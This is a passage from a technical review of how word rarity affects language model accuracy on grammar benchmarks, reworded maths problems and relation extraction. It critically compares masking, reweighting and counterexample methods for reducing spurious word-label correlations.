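The small average hides some large changes. White and Arase also asked the models outright whether each sentence was acceptable, and compared the probability of "Yes" for the two sentences. These are changes from the common band to the very rare one, in points, averaged over six models:

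| Contrast | Sentence probability | Yes/no question |
|---|---|---|
| Which noun "herself" can refer to | −9.9 | −17.9 |
| Whether a verb can be passive (first set) | −14.1 | −15.1 |
| Whether a verb can be passive (second set) | −9.6 | −13.5 |
| Whether a verb can drop its object | −1.6 | −14.4 |
| "Himself" or "herself" after a given noun | −7.5 | −8.5 |
| Verb agreement across a relative clause | +9.1 | +5.0 |

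The contrasts with large losses require knowledge of a particular word. "Splicers weren't readjusted" is acceptable and "Splicers weren't flounced" isn't, because "flounce" doesn't normally take an object, which you can't tell from its spelling. But you can see that "these reformist" lacks an "s" without knowing what a reformist is.

The passive pairs also contain two different verbs, so the penalty for rarity doesn't cancel, and a model may favour the more common verb. Verb frequency can't fully explain the losses, because they are just as large on the yes/no question, which depends less on how probable the words are.

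All seven models did better at agreement across a relative clause on pairs with very rare words, apparently because these words removed a misleading cue. In "This lieutenant who had shoved most sergeants has incorporated some takeovers", the familiar sequence "sergeants have" can lead a model to choose the plural verb. The very rare version replaces "sergeants" with "zombis", and "zombis have" is not a familiar sequence.

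People find rare words hard too. Three native speakers judged 720 of the pairs. On contrasts where the models had done worse with rare words, the speakers' accuracy on the pairs they felt able to decide fell from 97.7% with common words to 87.7% with very rare ones. They also declined to decide 32.5% of the time, up from 15.6%, mostly because they didn't know the words. When White and Arase kept only pairs on which at least two of the three speakers chose the intended sentence, the models' drop on the yes/no question shrank from 6.7 points to 4.2. Doubtful sentences may therefore account for about a third of the loss on these contrasts.

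White and Arase also checked whether the models did worse on rare words because their tokenizers split those words into more pieces. Very rare sentences average 14.0 tokens and common ones 9.7. Among pairs matched for length, about a third of the total, the average drop grew from 1.5 points to 2.4, so extra tokens don't explain the drop. Unfamiliar word combinations explain little of it either. In the very rare band, 86% of the closely linked word pairs (such as a verb and its object) never occur together in a large corpus of American English, compared with 18% in the common band. But within a band, accuracy differed by only 2.2 points between sentences with the most and least familiar combinations.

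The scoring method matters more than word frequency for chat models, which developers have trained further to follow instructions. The instruction-tuned Gemma-4-31B averaged 58.9% when scored by sentence probability and 88.3% when asked the yes/no question. Its yes/no score fell by 1.4 points from common to very rare words.

### Counting words in the model's own training text

A public word list can only approximate a model's training data. *LongTail-Swap* (Algayres, Saint-James and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by testing models whose whole training corpus is available. The models come from the BabyLM challenge, in which participants train language models on 10 million or 100 million words, closer to what a child hears than to the trillions of words used to train a commercial model. The paper tests eight model designs with around 125 million parameters, each trained on both corpora.

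They sorted nouns and verbs into bins by how often each occurs in the corpus, from once to more than 512 times. Then a much larger model, Llama-3.1-405B, wrote sentences with these words. Two sentences whose words came from the same bin formed a set of four:

- The *cat* is sleeping on the mat.
- The *boat* is sailing on the sea.
- The *boat* is sleeping on the mat.
- The *cat* is sailing on the sea.

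The first two are right and the last two are wrong. A model that always chose "cat" over "boat" would be right in only one of the two settings. Each word appears equally often in right and wrong sentences, so neither word alone reveals the answer. When Algayres and colleagues used simple pairs instead, scores on the word-form task described below no longer rose consistently with frequency.

A word that occurs only once in the training data may appear in a sentence that doesn't reveal its meaning. To check that each item was solvable, Algayres and colleagues showed Llama a training sentence in which they had replaced the word with an invented one, "blick". Llama then had to pick the correct new sentence. They kept an item only if Llama succeeded for both words, regardless of the order of the options.

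Two further tasks test grammar. One swaps forms of the same word ("He couldn't sleeping last night") and the other breaks agreement ("The strategists analyzes"). These are the drops in accuracy between the most and least frequent bins, in points:

| Task | 10 million words | 100 million words |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning | 31.9 | 29.1 |
| Word form | 19.9 | 17.5 |
| Agreement | 12.6 | 7.9 |
| Overall | 20.8 | 16.3 |

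Performance fell least on agreement and most on meaning, consistent with FreqBLiMP. Tokenization helps explain this pattern. Algayres and colleagues trained further models on single characters, pieces of words or whole words. The character models did best on both kinds of grammar item, probably because they can use an ending such as "-s" or "-ed" even on a word that was rare in training. For common words, models using larger units did better on meaning.

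Even for words that appeared only once in the training data, accuracy was well above the 50% expected from guessing. The whole-word model trained on 100 million words was an exception, scoring at chance on meaning for these words. It can't infer anything from a word's parts, and Algayres and colleagues suspect that it forgets words that appeared only once in its training data.

The test items are the weak point. One language model both wrote and checked them, and nobody reports how well people do on them. The list of rare verbs includes "lengthwise" and "meathead", which are not verbs, and one supposedly correct sentence has a neurosurgeon who "innervated" nerve endings. Taggers and language models are both less accurate on rare words, so such mistakes probably affect those words more than common ones. The mistakes could account for part of the drop, but hardly for 30 points.

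### Common and rare wordings of one problem

Lu, Z.L. and colleagues (2026), in *Adam's Law*, tested whether common wording helps models do useful tasks. They claim that among sentences with the same meaning, a model will do better with the more frequent one. To measure how frequent a sentence is, they take the geometric mean of its word frequencies:

sfreq(x) = (wfreq(x₁) × wfreq(x₂) × … × wfreq(x_K))^(1/K)

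where K is the number of words. Take "She bought the car" and "She purchased the automobile", with these invented frequencies per million words: "she" 3,000, "the" 50,000, "bought" 100, "car" 300, "purchased" 30 and "automobile" 10. Then

sfreq("She bought the car") = (3,000 × 100 × 50,000 × 300)^(1/4) ≈ 1,456

sfreq("She purchased the automobile") = (3,000 × 30 × 50,000 × 10)^(1/4) ≈ 461

The first sentence is about 3.2 times as frequent, or half a point higher on the Zipf scale, although "car" is 30 times as frequent as "automobile". The unchanged words dilute the difference. In a 25-word problem, the same two replacements would change sentence frequency by a factor of only 1.2. The measure also ignores word order, and adding "the" a few times raises it.

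Lu and colleagues applied this to GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. GPT-4o-mini wrote ten versions of each problem in "more common, simpler words" and ten in "less common, more complex words". Three annotators then checked the versions with the most and least frequent wording, and a problem stayed in the dataset only if all three were sure that both versions meant the same as the original. This left 738 of the 1,319 problems. Lu and colleagues did the same with CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday-knowledge questions, and kept 575 pairs.

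| Model | Maths, rare wording | Maths, common wording | Commonsense, rare | Commonsense, common |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 60.7 | 68.7 | 67.5 | 69.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 63.6 | 71.5 | 70.4 | 72.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 80.5 | 88.8 | 75.3 | 77.0 |

The commonsense gaps are 10 to 13 questions each. Any one of them could be due to chance, though all three are in the same direction. The mathematics gaps of about 8 points are too large to be due to chance.

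### Why the mathematics scores look wrong

Lu and colleagues don't give scores for the original wording of the problems, but Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found in *Same Question, Different Answers* that Qwen2.5-7B solved 91.0% of GSM8K problems as originally written. In *Adam's Law*, the same model solved 59.5% of the rare versions and 67.1% of the common ones.

The choice of problems can't explain a shortfall that large. Even if Qwen solved all 581 discarded problems, a score of 91% on the whole set would imply about 84% on the remaining 738.

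The rewriting can have made at most about 11% of the common versions unsolvable, because Llama-3.3-70B solved 88.8% of them. The Qwen models also stopped improving with size, scoring 67.1% at 7 billion parameters, 69.0% at 14 billion and 68.6% at 72 billion. A flawed test set-up seems the most likely main reason for the low scores. It would produce this kind of ceiling if, for example, it cut off long answers or failed to recognize some correct ones.

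It doesn't explain the gap between the two wordings, since Llama's gap is as large as the others'. Flaws in the rare versions could explain it. GPT-4o-mini's gap is 59 problems, so if the complex wording made 59 of the 738 rare versions ambiguous or wrong, that would explain the whole gap. The annotators were meant to prevent this, but one of the rare rewrites that Lu and colleagues print (from their translation data) changes the meaning by replacing "child abuse" with "child exploitation".

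Two other details make damage more plausible. First, stronger models didn't have smaller gaps. Among the Qwen models, the gap was 5.2 points at 0.5 billion parameters and 7.6 at 72 billion. Larger models should cope better with unfamiliar words, but broken problems can lower their scores more because they would otherwise solve more of them. Second, Lu and colleagues report that no problem went from right to wrong when the wording became more common. That's surprising, because rewording questions usually changes models' answers in both directions. Faghih and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B answered some paraphrases correctly and others incorrectly for 22% of GSM8K problems, as did GPT-4o for 16%, even with the randomness in their output turned off.

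Rewording a problem lowers accuracy even when nobody asks for rare words. In the same study, 13 models were tested on GSM8K, and their accuracy averaged over all wordings of a problem was 3.3 to 6.4 points lower than on the original wording. Qwen2.5-7B lost 6.2 points and GPT-4o lost 4.9. *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025) found drops of 6 to 10 points on school science questions. If the common versions in *Adam's Law* stayed closer to the original problems than the rare ones did, some of the 8-point difference would come from the amount of rewriting.

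Finally, the instruction specified complexity as well as rarity. The rare versions scored two school grades harder on the Flesch-Kincaid scale, which is based on syllable counts and sentence length. Rare words tend to be long, so part of this is unavoidable, but the rare versions also had more deeply nested grammar. In 144 translation pairs with equal nesting, the common versions still scored 4.8 BLEU points higher. Lu and colleagues don't report such a comparison for mathematics.

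DeepSeek-V3 scored higher on common wording in 99 of 100 languages, but this may be due as much to the BLEU metric as to the model. BLEU measures how many words and phrases a translation shares with a reference, and the reference here translates the original sentence. A faithful translation of an unusual paraphrase will share less with that reference and therefore score lower.

*Adam's Law* is decent evidence that elaborate rewording hurts performance, but it is unclear how much of the 8 points comes from word frequency. It would help to know whether people could still solve the rare versions and whether different models failed on the same ones, since shared failures would suggest that the rewording had damaged the text.

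### Rewriting inputs into common wording

Lu and colleagues conclude from their result that a program could generate paraphrases of a prompt and send the model the one with the highest sentence frequency. Their mathematics test doesn't show that this would help, because it compares a common rewrite with a rare one, while a user has to choose between a rewrite and the original. If ordinary paraphrasing lowers accuracy on GSM8K by around 5 points, leaving the problem unchanged may well be better.

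An automatic rewriter would also have no annotators to check its output. In 44% of the problems, at least one annotator doubted that both rewrites kept the original meaning. Lu and colleagues say that paraphrasing can change the meaning, which is why they needed people to check the rewrites.

The effect of rewording depends on the task. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026) measured how changing a prompt's words affects performance, though the changes were not specifically from rare to common words. On average, performance rose by 21.9% in deciding whether a question is answerable and by 15.4% in filling in blanks, but fell by 13.6% in information extraction and 16.2% in recognising names. Those losses matter for relation extraction, where the exact names in a sentence are part of the question.

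A gentler method keeps the original question and adds paraphrases as context. When Faghih and colleagues had models paraphrase factual questions before answering them, six of seven models gave more correct answers, but several mainly attempted more questions. GPT-3.5's correct answers rose from 9.2% to 12.3% of questions, while its wrong answers rose from 39.5% to 68.2%. It therefore got a smaller share of its attempted questions right.

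When a word is rare in a model's training data, providing an example of its use may help more than replacing it. Algayres and colleagues put a training sentence containing the rare word before each test sentence. This raised accuracy on the meaning task by about 5 points for words that occurred fewer than eight times, but lowered accuracy for more frequent words and on the grammar tasks.

### What real pretraining counts add

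LongTail-Swap has true counts, but only for tiny models. Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, worked with larger ones, which they trained from scratch on four different web corpora. For each corpus and benchmark they computed

UCE = −Σ Q(w) log P(w)

where Q(w) is a word's share of the benchmark text and P(w) is its share of the training corpus. This is the same quantity as the sentence frequency in *Adam's Law*, on a logarithmic scale and with the sign reversed. Lu and colleagues keep the word counts fixed and change the wording, while Kim and colleagues keep the wording fixed and change the corpus. With logarithms to base 2, UCE falls by one bit when the benchmark's words become twice as common in the training text, on (geometric) average.

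Across ten benchmarks and models of up to 3.36 billion parameters, training on corpora with lower UCE gave higher accuracy. Corpora differ in many ways besides word frequencies, so Kim and colleagues also ran an experiment within one corpus. They discarded the documents that raised UCE most for a group of seven benchmarks and trained models on equal amounts of the rest. Accuracy on those benchmarks rose almost linearly, by about 14 points for each bit that UCE fell. There was no such trend on four other benchmarks.

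This is the best evidence that exposure to a test's vocabulary improves accuracy on the test. But the effect isn't due to word frequency alone, because documents that share a benchmark's words also tend to share its topics and facts. For example, training on documents that contain "photosynthesis" may improve accuracy on a science benchmark because they explain photosynthesis.

Other studies compare models' predictions with counts of word sequences. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) correlated the probabilities each model gave to words with counts from that model's own training text. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) found that when OLMo 2 models link years with verb tenses, their predictions follow the counts in their training data. Such studies help explain the probabilities a model gives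 to words, but FreqBLiMP shows that these can change a great deal while accuracy stays the same.

A version of LongTail-Swap could now be built for larger models, because its code works on any English corpus and *The COUNT* (2026) has released counts of short sequences for all of Dolma 3, a pretraining corpus.

### Why the drops differ so much in size

The range of frequencies isn't the reason. In the 10-million-word corpus, a word that occurs 512 times has a Zipf value of 4.7 and a word that occurs once has 2.0. That 2.7-point difference is only a little larger than the 2.2 points between the common and very rare bands of FreqBLiMP.

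The models differ in how often the rare words appeared in their training text. A typical very rare word in FreqBLiMP would occur about 70,000 times in a trillion words of ordinary text, but less than once in 10 million words. In a large model's training text, it's rare only in comparison with other words. The BabyLM results fit this, since ten times as much training text reduced the overall drop from 20.8 points to 16.3.

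The two benchmarks also define rare words differently. LongTail-Swap excludes a word if related forms are common, so a rare plural of a familiar noun doesn't count. FreqBLiMP treats each form separately, so it includes some words, such as "readjusted", that a model could work out from more familiar related words.

A third difference is what the items test. LongTail-Swap gives a third of its weight to meaning, where the drops are largest, while many of FreqBLiMP's contrasts depend on visible word endings. On FreqBLiMP's passives, which require knowledge of the verb, large models lost 10 to 15 points, closer to the LongTail-Swap figures than to FreqBLiMP's average. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) makes a similar distinction for heavily compressed small models, which can still write rare words that they can no longer define.

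External word counts probably matter less. They put some words in the wrong frequency band, which makes any effect of frequency look smaller. But sentence probability fell steadily as the wordfreq values fell for every model in FreqBLiMP, so the counts must be roughly right.

Unlike the minimal-pair tests, the mathematics test scores a final answer. A model that misreads one word of a problem gets no credit, whereas in a minimal pair the same rare word usually affects both sentences. Lu and colleagues offer a proof that, under certain assumptions, frequent sentences have higher probability. They acknowledge that the link between higher probability and better answers is only a hypothesis, and FreqBLiMP gives a reason to doubt it.

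### What carries over to word-label correlation

For a large model, then, rarity by itself may lower accuracy very little when the answer depends on the form of a sentence. Rarity matters more in relation extraction, because a model has to know what an aerodrome is to see that one serves a town. The drop in accuracy there could be closer to the drop for passives than to the average. To correct a word-swap result for rarity, a tester therefore has to measure the drop on the same task with frequency-matched control swaps, not take it from a grammar benchmark.

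These tests also suggest that common wording is not always safer. Agreement improved when "zombis" replaced "sergeants", because models had learned a habit tied to the more common word. In natural language inference, models tend to favour the conclusion with the more common wording, so a program that simplified only the second statement could push a model towards "entailment".

The sets of four in LongTail-Swap would also be useful for testing relation extraction. A test could put "airport" and "aerodrome" each into one sentence where the transport-hub label is right and one where it's wrong, like the sentence about the Haitian airline's headquarters. A model that assigns the hub label only when it sees "airport", and always does so then, would get exactly half of these right. It would miss the label in the "aerodrome" sentence where it belongs and wrongly assign it in the "airport" sentence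 where it doesn't.

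## Training methods that use word frequency

In the invented training set, 100 of the 10,000 sentences break the rule about "airport". Fifty are hub sentences without the word, and 50 contain the word but have another label. Giving the first group more weight in training should help the model cope with lost cues, while giving the second group more weight should help it cope with misleading cues. Most debiasing methods for single words either create more sentences of one kind or the other, or give more weight to existing ones. These methods also need a way to choose the words, and frequency is a weak guide.

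### Masking keywords

The 2020 relation-extraction experiment hid frequent words, such as "airport" in a hub sentence, and kept the labels. Moon, Mo and colleagues (2020) tried to address both kinds of failure in *MASKER*. In their example, a classifier for texts about the company Apple may wrongly accept "I ate an apple this morning" and miss a sentence that mentions Tim Cook but not Apple.

They added two penalties to the usual training loss:

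- **Reconstruction.** Training hides each keyword with probability 0.5, and the model has to work out the hidden keywords from the rest of the text.
- **Equal probabilities.** Training hides each of the *other* words with probability 0.9. Little except the keywords remains, so the model should give every label the same probability.

The total is

L = L_label + λ₁ L_reconstruction + λ₂ L_equal

with very small values for λ₁ and λ₂ (0.001 or less). Reconstruction makes the model learn from the context, which should help when a cue is missing. The second penalty discourages confident answers based on keywords alone, which should help when a cue misleads. Simply hiding keywords and keeping the label, as in the 2020 experiment, worked less well than reconstruction.

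When Moon and colleagues trained BERT on food reviews and tested it on film reviews from the SST-2 dataset, MASKER raised accuracy from 67.6% to 80.0%. Accuracy on food reviews stayed at 96.5%. MASKER also raised the AUC from 80.6 to 85.5 in a test where the model had to recognise reviews of products outside its categories, even though these reviews often shared keywords with those categories.

Moon and colleagues chose keywords in two ways. One used the attention scores of an ordinary fine-tuned model, which indicate how much weight it gives each word. The other used a version of TF-IDF:

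score = (0.5 + 0.5 × count in the class / count of the class's most common word) × log(number of classes / number of classes containing the word)

The second way of picking keywords is called "frequency-based", but word frequency can only move the first factor of the score between 0.5 and 1. In the invented training set, "aerodrome" occurs with only one of the 20 relations and scores about 1.5. "Airport" is over 100 times as common, but it can't score above 0.7 because it occurs with ten relations. The score favors words that occur with few relations, which probably explains why the method picked odd keywords such as "305".

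The experiment also included a control that masked random words. BERT learned from one set of reviews and was tested on another, in six combinations of training and test data. Without masking, its average accuracy over the six was 81.3%.

| How they chose the keywords | Reconstruction only | Equal probabilities only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 84.3 | 85.7 | not reported |
| By TF-IDF | 82.9 | 84.2 | not reported |
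| By attention | 85.4 | 84.7 | 87.5 |

Random words gave about 70% of the full method's gain, and TF-IDF keywords did slightly worse than random ones. Some scores vary by several points between runs, so the order of the first two rows may be due to chance. Still, much of the benefit seems to come from training on damaged text in general. In the test with unfamiliar products, TF-IDF keywords beat random ones by about a point, so the choice of words may matter more when cues are misleading.

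### Masking words that influence the model

Instead of one keyword list for the whole dataset, Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *DBR*, pick words separately for each example. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Fine-tune BERT in the usual way.
2. Find the three tokens in each example that most influence the probability of the correct label. The method for this, integrated gradients, adds up how the prediction responds as the input changes gradually from a blank to the real text.
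3. Train a very small network to predict the label from those three tokens alone. The more confident it is, the more likely the next step is to mask the tokens.
4. Train a new BERT model to give similar predictions with and without the masked tokens.

The loss in the last step is

L = L_label + λ × JSD(prediction for the original, prediction for the masked version)

where JSD, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, is zero if the two predictions are identical. DBR therefore acts on a word's influence, without using its frequency or its word-label correlation directly. It trains for lost cues, because the prediction has to survive without the words.

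On FEVER, the fact-checking dataset, accuracy rose from 85.6% to 86.4% on the original test and from 55.1% to 59.2% on an altered one. On MNLI, accuracy stayed at 84.5% but rose from 77.0% to 78.8% on the "hard" items, which a hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong. Masking the three tokens in every example removed the whole gain on the altered FEVER test. This is unsurprising because the most influential word in a sentence is often one that should matter, such as "not".

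Li and colleagues used local mutual information only to describe the words that DBR had already picked. The list for contradiction began with "not", "no" and "never", but the list for entailment began with "the", "and" and "can". When they stopped masking words in the top ten for both labels, accuracy rose from 68.6% to 68.9% on HANS, a test of the word-overlap shortcut, and from 59.2% to 59.4% on the altered FEVER test. They concluded that masking frequent but uninformative words harms a model's understanding.

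That may well be true, but these results hardly support it. The altered FEVER test has 712 examples, so 0.2 points is one or two answers. On a second version of the test, the score fell by 0.2 points.

### Giving counterexamples more weight

Weighting leaves the text alone and changes how much each example adds to the loss. Schuster and colleagues did this for FEVER in 2019. They gave each training claim *i* an extra weight α_i, which makes the weighted share of label *c* among claims containing phrase *w*

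b(w, c) = Σ (1 + α_i) over claims with *w* and label *c* / Σ (1 + α_i) over all claims with *w*

Before training, they chose the weights that minimise

Σ_w max_c b(w, c) + λ‖α‖

The first term is small when no label dominates any phrase, and the second keeps the weights from growing too large. Claims that pair a phrase with a label other than its usual one count for more. The refuted share for "did not" fell from 83% to 35%, close to the one third expected with three labels.

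One method reweights training examples to reduce the correlation between phrases and labels, so that the model relies less on misleading cues. Each phrase counts once in the sum used to choose the weights, however common it is. The method also needs counterexamples, because if a phrase appears with only one label, that label's share is 100% whatever the weights are.

To test the method, Schuster and colleagues wrote a second claim and a second piece of evidence for each original claim-evidence pair, stating the opposite facts. They then crossed the pairs so that every claim appeared once with supporting evidence and once with refuting evidence. As a result, no phrase in a claim can predict the label in this symmetric test.

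| Model | Original test | Symmetric test |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 86.2 → 84.6 | 58.3 → 61.6 |
| ESIM (an older network) | 80.8 → 76.0 | 55.9 → 59.3 |

ESIM lost more on the original test than it gained on the symmetric one. BERT's gain of 3.3 points is also modest, given how much the baseline varies. In *Learning from others' mistakes* (2020), ordinary BERT scored only 55.1% on the symmetric test, with a spread of 1.5 points between runs. Later methods did better. The best one in *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora* (2019), which doesn't need word counts, gained 9.8 points by combining the main model's predictions during training with those of a deliberately biased model.

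### Weighting by the chance of selection

Zadrozny's correction for selection bias weights each example by the inverse of its chance of selection, but that chance is usually unknown. *Selection Bias Explorations and Debias Methods for Natural Language Sentence Matching Datasets* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2019) presents a way to apply the idea to pairs of Quora questions, where the task is to spot duplicates. The cue to the label here is how often a whole sentence occurs in the dataset. A classifier given only three such counts and none of the text got 79.6% right, against 50% for guessing.

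The method assumes that whoever built the dataset wanted either a duplicate or a non-duplicate each time, with odds that depended on the cue, and kept a pair only if its label matched. If the two labels are equally common overall, each example's weight is 1 divided by its label's observed share among examples with the same cue. If 90 of 100 pairs with the same cue are duplicates, each duplicate gets a weight of 1/0.9 and each non-duplicate gets 1/0.1, so each group's weights add up to 100.

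Training with these weights lowered a small LSTM's accuracy on the original test from 84.0% to 82.9%. On a set of sentences paired with themselves, which are all duplicates, accuracy rose from 89.5% to 92.6%. It also rose on two datasets from other sources, from 51.9% to 56.8% and from 65.0% to 66.1%. On the first of these, 56.8% is still below the accuracy of about two thirds that always giving the more common label would achieve.

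The same method can treat "contains 'airport'" as the cue. Only 5% of the invented sentences have the hub label, so the calculation needs the general formula. If *p* is the observed share of hub labels among sentences with the same cue, the chance that the builder wanted a hub sentence is

P(hub wanted) = 0.95p / (0.95p + 0.05(1 − p))

A hub sentence gets a weight of 1 divided by this chance, and any other sentence gets 1 divided by the remaining chance.

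| Sentences | Number | Weight of each | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hub label, "airport" present | 450 | 1.006 | 453 |
| Hub label, "airport" absent | 50 | 10.9 | 547 |
| Other label, "airport" present | 50 | 172 | 8,600 |
| Other label, "airport" absent | 9,450 | 1.10 | 10,400 |

After weighting, the hub share is 5% with or without "airport". The correction changes only the correlation, and it gives more weight to both kinds of counterexample, so it should help with both lost and misleading cues.

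But half a percent of the sentences now carry 43% of the weight, so a few odd or mislabelled ones could badly distort what the model learns. Zhang and colleagues had the same problem, with weights ranging from 0.51 to 4,953. The method also assumes that the cue is unrelated to the label in the text the model is meant for. That is reasonable when the cue is how often a sentence occurs in a dataset, but not when it is the word "airport", which is good evidence of a hub even there.

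### Less-Learn-Shortcut, which counts frequency directly

Du and colleagues proposed a weighting method in 2022 that has frequency in its formula. It gives *less* weight to examples that contain biased words. The score of a biased word is

b(w) = biased degree + α × frequency

where biased degree is the share of the word's examples that have its main label. An example's score b(e) is the average over the biased words in it. (If a pair's word overlap points to a different label than its biased words do, the lowest of their scores replaces the average.) The example's weight is then

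weight = 1 − β × (b(e) − lowest score) / (highest score − lowest score)

Examples without biased words keep a weight of 1.

Du and colleagues don't give their values for α and β. If α is 0.005, β is 0.5 and the scores in the dataset run from 0.83 to 1.53, "handy" (33 matches in 35 pairs) and "float" (none in five) lead to these weights:

| | Score | Weight with frequency | Weight without frequency |
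|---|---|---|---|
| Pair with "handy" | 0.943 + 0.175 = 1.118 | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| Pair with "float" | 1.000 + 0.025 = 1.025 | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| Pair with both | average = 1.071 | 0.83 | 0.57 |

The last column sets α to zero, so scores run from 0.8 to 1. Including frequency reverses the order for any α above about 0.002, so that "handy" pairs lose more weight than "float" pairs. It can also distort the weights, because frequency has no upper limit. A biased word that occurs in 1,000 pairs would score at least 5.8 and stretch the scale so much that the weight of a "handy" pair would rise to 0.97.

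The weight doesn't depend on the example's label. The two "handy" pairs that aren't matches get the same 0.79 as the 33 that are, provided they contain no other biased words. "Handy" now counts as if it occurred 28 times instead of 35, but 94% of its pairs are still matches. Although the score uses both frequency and correlation, the weighting mainly reduces effective frequency. The theory of Im and colleagues implies that this should weaken the shortcut early in training, but it doesn't remove the reason to learn it. Examples where the cue is misleading get no extra weight, and examples without the cue gain weight only relative to those with it.

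The gains were small:

| Model | LCQMC (original) | DuQM (tricky pairs) | OPPO (voice assistant) | HANS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 87.2 → 87.9 | 68.0 → 69.2 | 82.0 → 81.8 | 57.7 → 59.3 |
| ERNIE | 87.6 → 88.2 | 70.1 → 71.7 | 82.6 → 82.5 | 62.6 → 64.8 |
| RoBERTa | 87.6 → 88.5 | 72.9 → 74.2 | 82.6 → 82.8 | 74.3 → 74.9 |

Du and colleagues trained the models in the HANS column on SNLI, and accuracy on the original SNLI test changed by at most about 0.1 points. The method made almost no difference on OPPO, which contains real queries from a different source. It also made almost no difference after training on MNLI (52.0% to 52.2% on HANS), where biased words are very rare.

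Du and colleagues also tested a version without the frequency term. Across three models and three altered tests, adding the term (before any adjustment for word overlap) raised five scores and lowered four, with an average change of about zero. These results don't support their conclusion that considering frequency helps. Adjusting for word overlap had a larger effect, raising scores on DuQM and HANS by about half a point on average.

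### Adding examples that go against the pattern

A developer can also copy the counterexamples. *No More Distractions*, a student project from 2024, did this for the ten SNLI words with the highest z-scores. For each word, the algorithm calculates how many more examples each under-represented label needs, then copies random examples to fill a fifth of the shortfall at a time. It takes the words in turn and recalculates the shortfalls as it goes, because one sentence can contain several of the words. The z-score reflects both frequency and correlation, but the copying acts on correlation and trains the model for cases where the cue is misleading.

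After ten rounds, the training set had grown by about 9%. The new model did better on several words when they appeared with an unusual label. Accuracy on such examples rose from 85% to 92% for "alone" and from 83% to 91% for "outdoors". But accuracy fell from 98% to 91% for "outdoors" with its usual label.

Overall accuracy rose by 0.5 points, but only by 0.3 on examples containing the ten words. Most of the improvement came from sentences the method hadn't targeted, so much of it may have been chance or an effect of the extra training. The project had no altered test set.

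Copies add no new information, but language models can now write new counterexamples. Román Jaimes (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, first changed how to find the phrases. Local mutual information ranks "in the" as the top cue for contradiction in SNLI, because it occurs 33,127 times, though only 42% of those examples are contradictions. His version uses the logarithm of the count:

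LF-LMI(w, l) = log(count of *w* with *l*) × log(p(l | w) / p(l))

"In the" then scores only about 2.2. The highest score, 8.3, goes to "nobody is", which occurs 1,784 times, always with the contradiction label. This scoring seems a sensible compromise between frequency and correlation.

GPT-5-mini then edited the premises of examples with top-ranked phrases so that the label changed while the hypothesis stayed the same. For instance, one edited premise has two boys jumping on a trampoline "inside", which makes the hypothesis "The boys are outside" false. Two language models had to approve each edit. Training on both the original and edited examples pairs each phrase with conflicting labels, which prepares the model for misleading cues.

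Román Jaimes found that the share of examples where the model got both versions right rose from 63.5% to 81.0%, while accuracy on the original test fell only from 89.4% to 88.4%. Half the training data in each pass was a fresh random sample of ordinary SNLI. Without that sample, accuracy on the original test fell to 84.1%. However, the same pipeline produced the training and test edits, so the model may partly have learned how GPT-5-mini changes a premise. He also used ELECTRA-small, which is a very small model by current standards.

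### Keeping unrelated words apart

None of the weighting or copying methods can help if the data has no counterexamples. In *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis*, Chew, Lin and colleagues (2024) tested this case by fine-tuning RoBERTa on Amazon reviews selected so that "book" appeared only in positive reviews and "movie" only in negative ones.

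A language model represents each word as a list of numbers, and words with similar numbers are neighbours. Before fine-tuning, the neighbours of "movie" included "film" and "music". Afterwards they included "disappointing" and "flawed". Chew and colleagues measure this shift with

spurious score = (1/K) Σ |f(neighbour *i* before) − f(neighbour *i* after)|

where f is the probability of a positive label according to a reference model, and K is 100. "Movie" scored 67.4 and "film", which they hadn't tied to a label, scored 0.03.

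The remedy, called NFL ("doN't Forget your Language"), limits how far fine-tuning can move the model from its pretrained state. One version freezes the language model and trains only the final classifier. Another penalises changes to the model's internal weights, and a third trains only a short added prompt and the classifier. The robust test contains ordinary reviews that mention "book" or "movie", so a model that relies on those words will often predict the wrong label.

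| Training | Biased test | Robust test |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 95.7 | 53.3 |
| Frozen language model | 89.5 | 77.3 |
| Penalty on weight changes | 95.3 | 91.3 |
| Trained prompt | 94.2 | 92.9 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on unbiased data | 94.8 | 95.6 |

This gain is much larger than any from the weighting methods, but the bias was also much stronger than in most real data. NFL relies on the model having learned sensible word meanings in pretraining, so it can't correct a bias learned there. It doesn't use frequency or correlation and needs no list of words.

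Chew and colleagues also looked for spurious correlations that occur naturally. In a dataset of toxic comments, 94% of the examples with "Canada" had the same label, and fine-tuning changed the word's nearest neighbours from other countries to insults. Human annotators agreed that about half of the top-scoring words in each dataset were spurious. The scores in the table, however, come from correlations that Chew and colleagues created.

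### Successors for large language models

Gui and Ji (2025) use a later form of masking in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in LLMs via Causality-Aware Post-Training*. They used GPT-4o-mini to replace the events in logic and causal reasoning problems, such as "husbands set the alarm", with random capital letters, and then fine-tuned the 3-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-3B on the result. They replaced the events in the test problems in the same way. Rewriting inputs into common wording also changes the text at test time, but this method aims to remove the familiar words altogether.

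The scores below are for models trained to write out their reasoning, tested on a set of logic problems called PrOntoQA. Some test problems contradict common sense, which makes familiar words misleading. Others use nonsense words, so the models have no familiar words to rely on.

| Training data | Fits common sense | Contradicts it | Nonsense words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 examples, original words | 99.5 | 70.8 | 79.0 |
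| 100 examples, letters | 87.5 | 82.5 | 81.0 |
| 90% of the dataset, original words | 100 | 74.0 | 83.8 |
| 90% of the dataset, letters | 99.5 | 93.0 | 96.8 |

With plenty of data, the letters helped a lot and barely reduced accuracy on ordinary problems, but with 100 examples that accuracy fell by 12 points. On CLadder, a set of causal reasoning problems, letters raised scores by 7 to 9 points with 100 examples but made little difference with 90% of the data.

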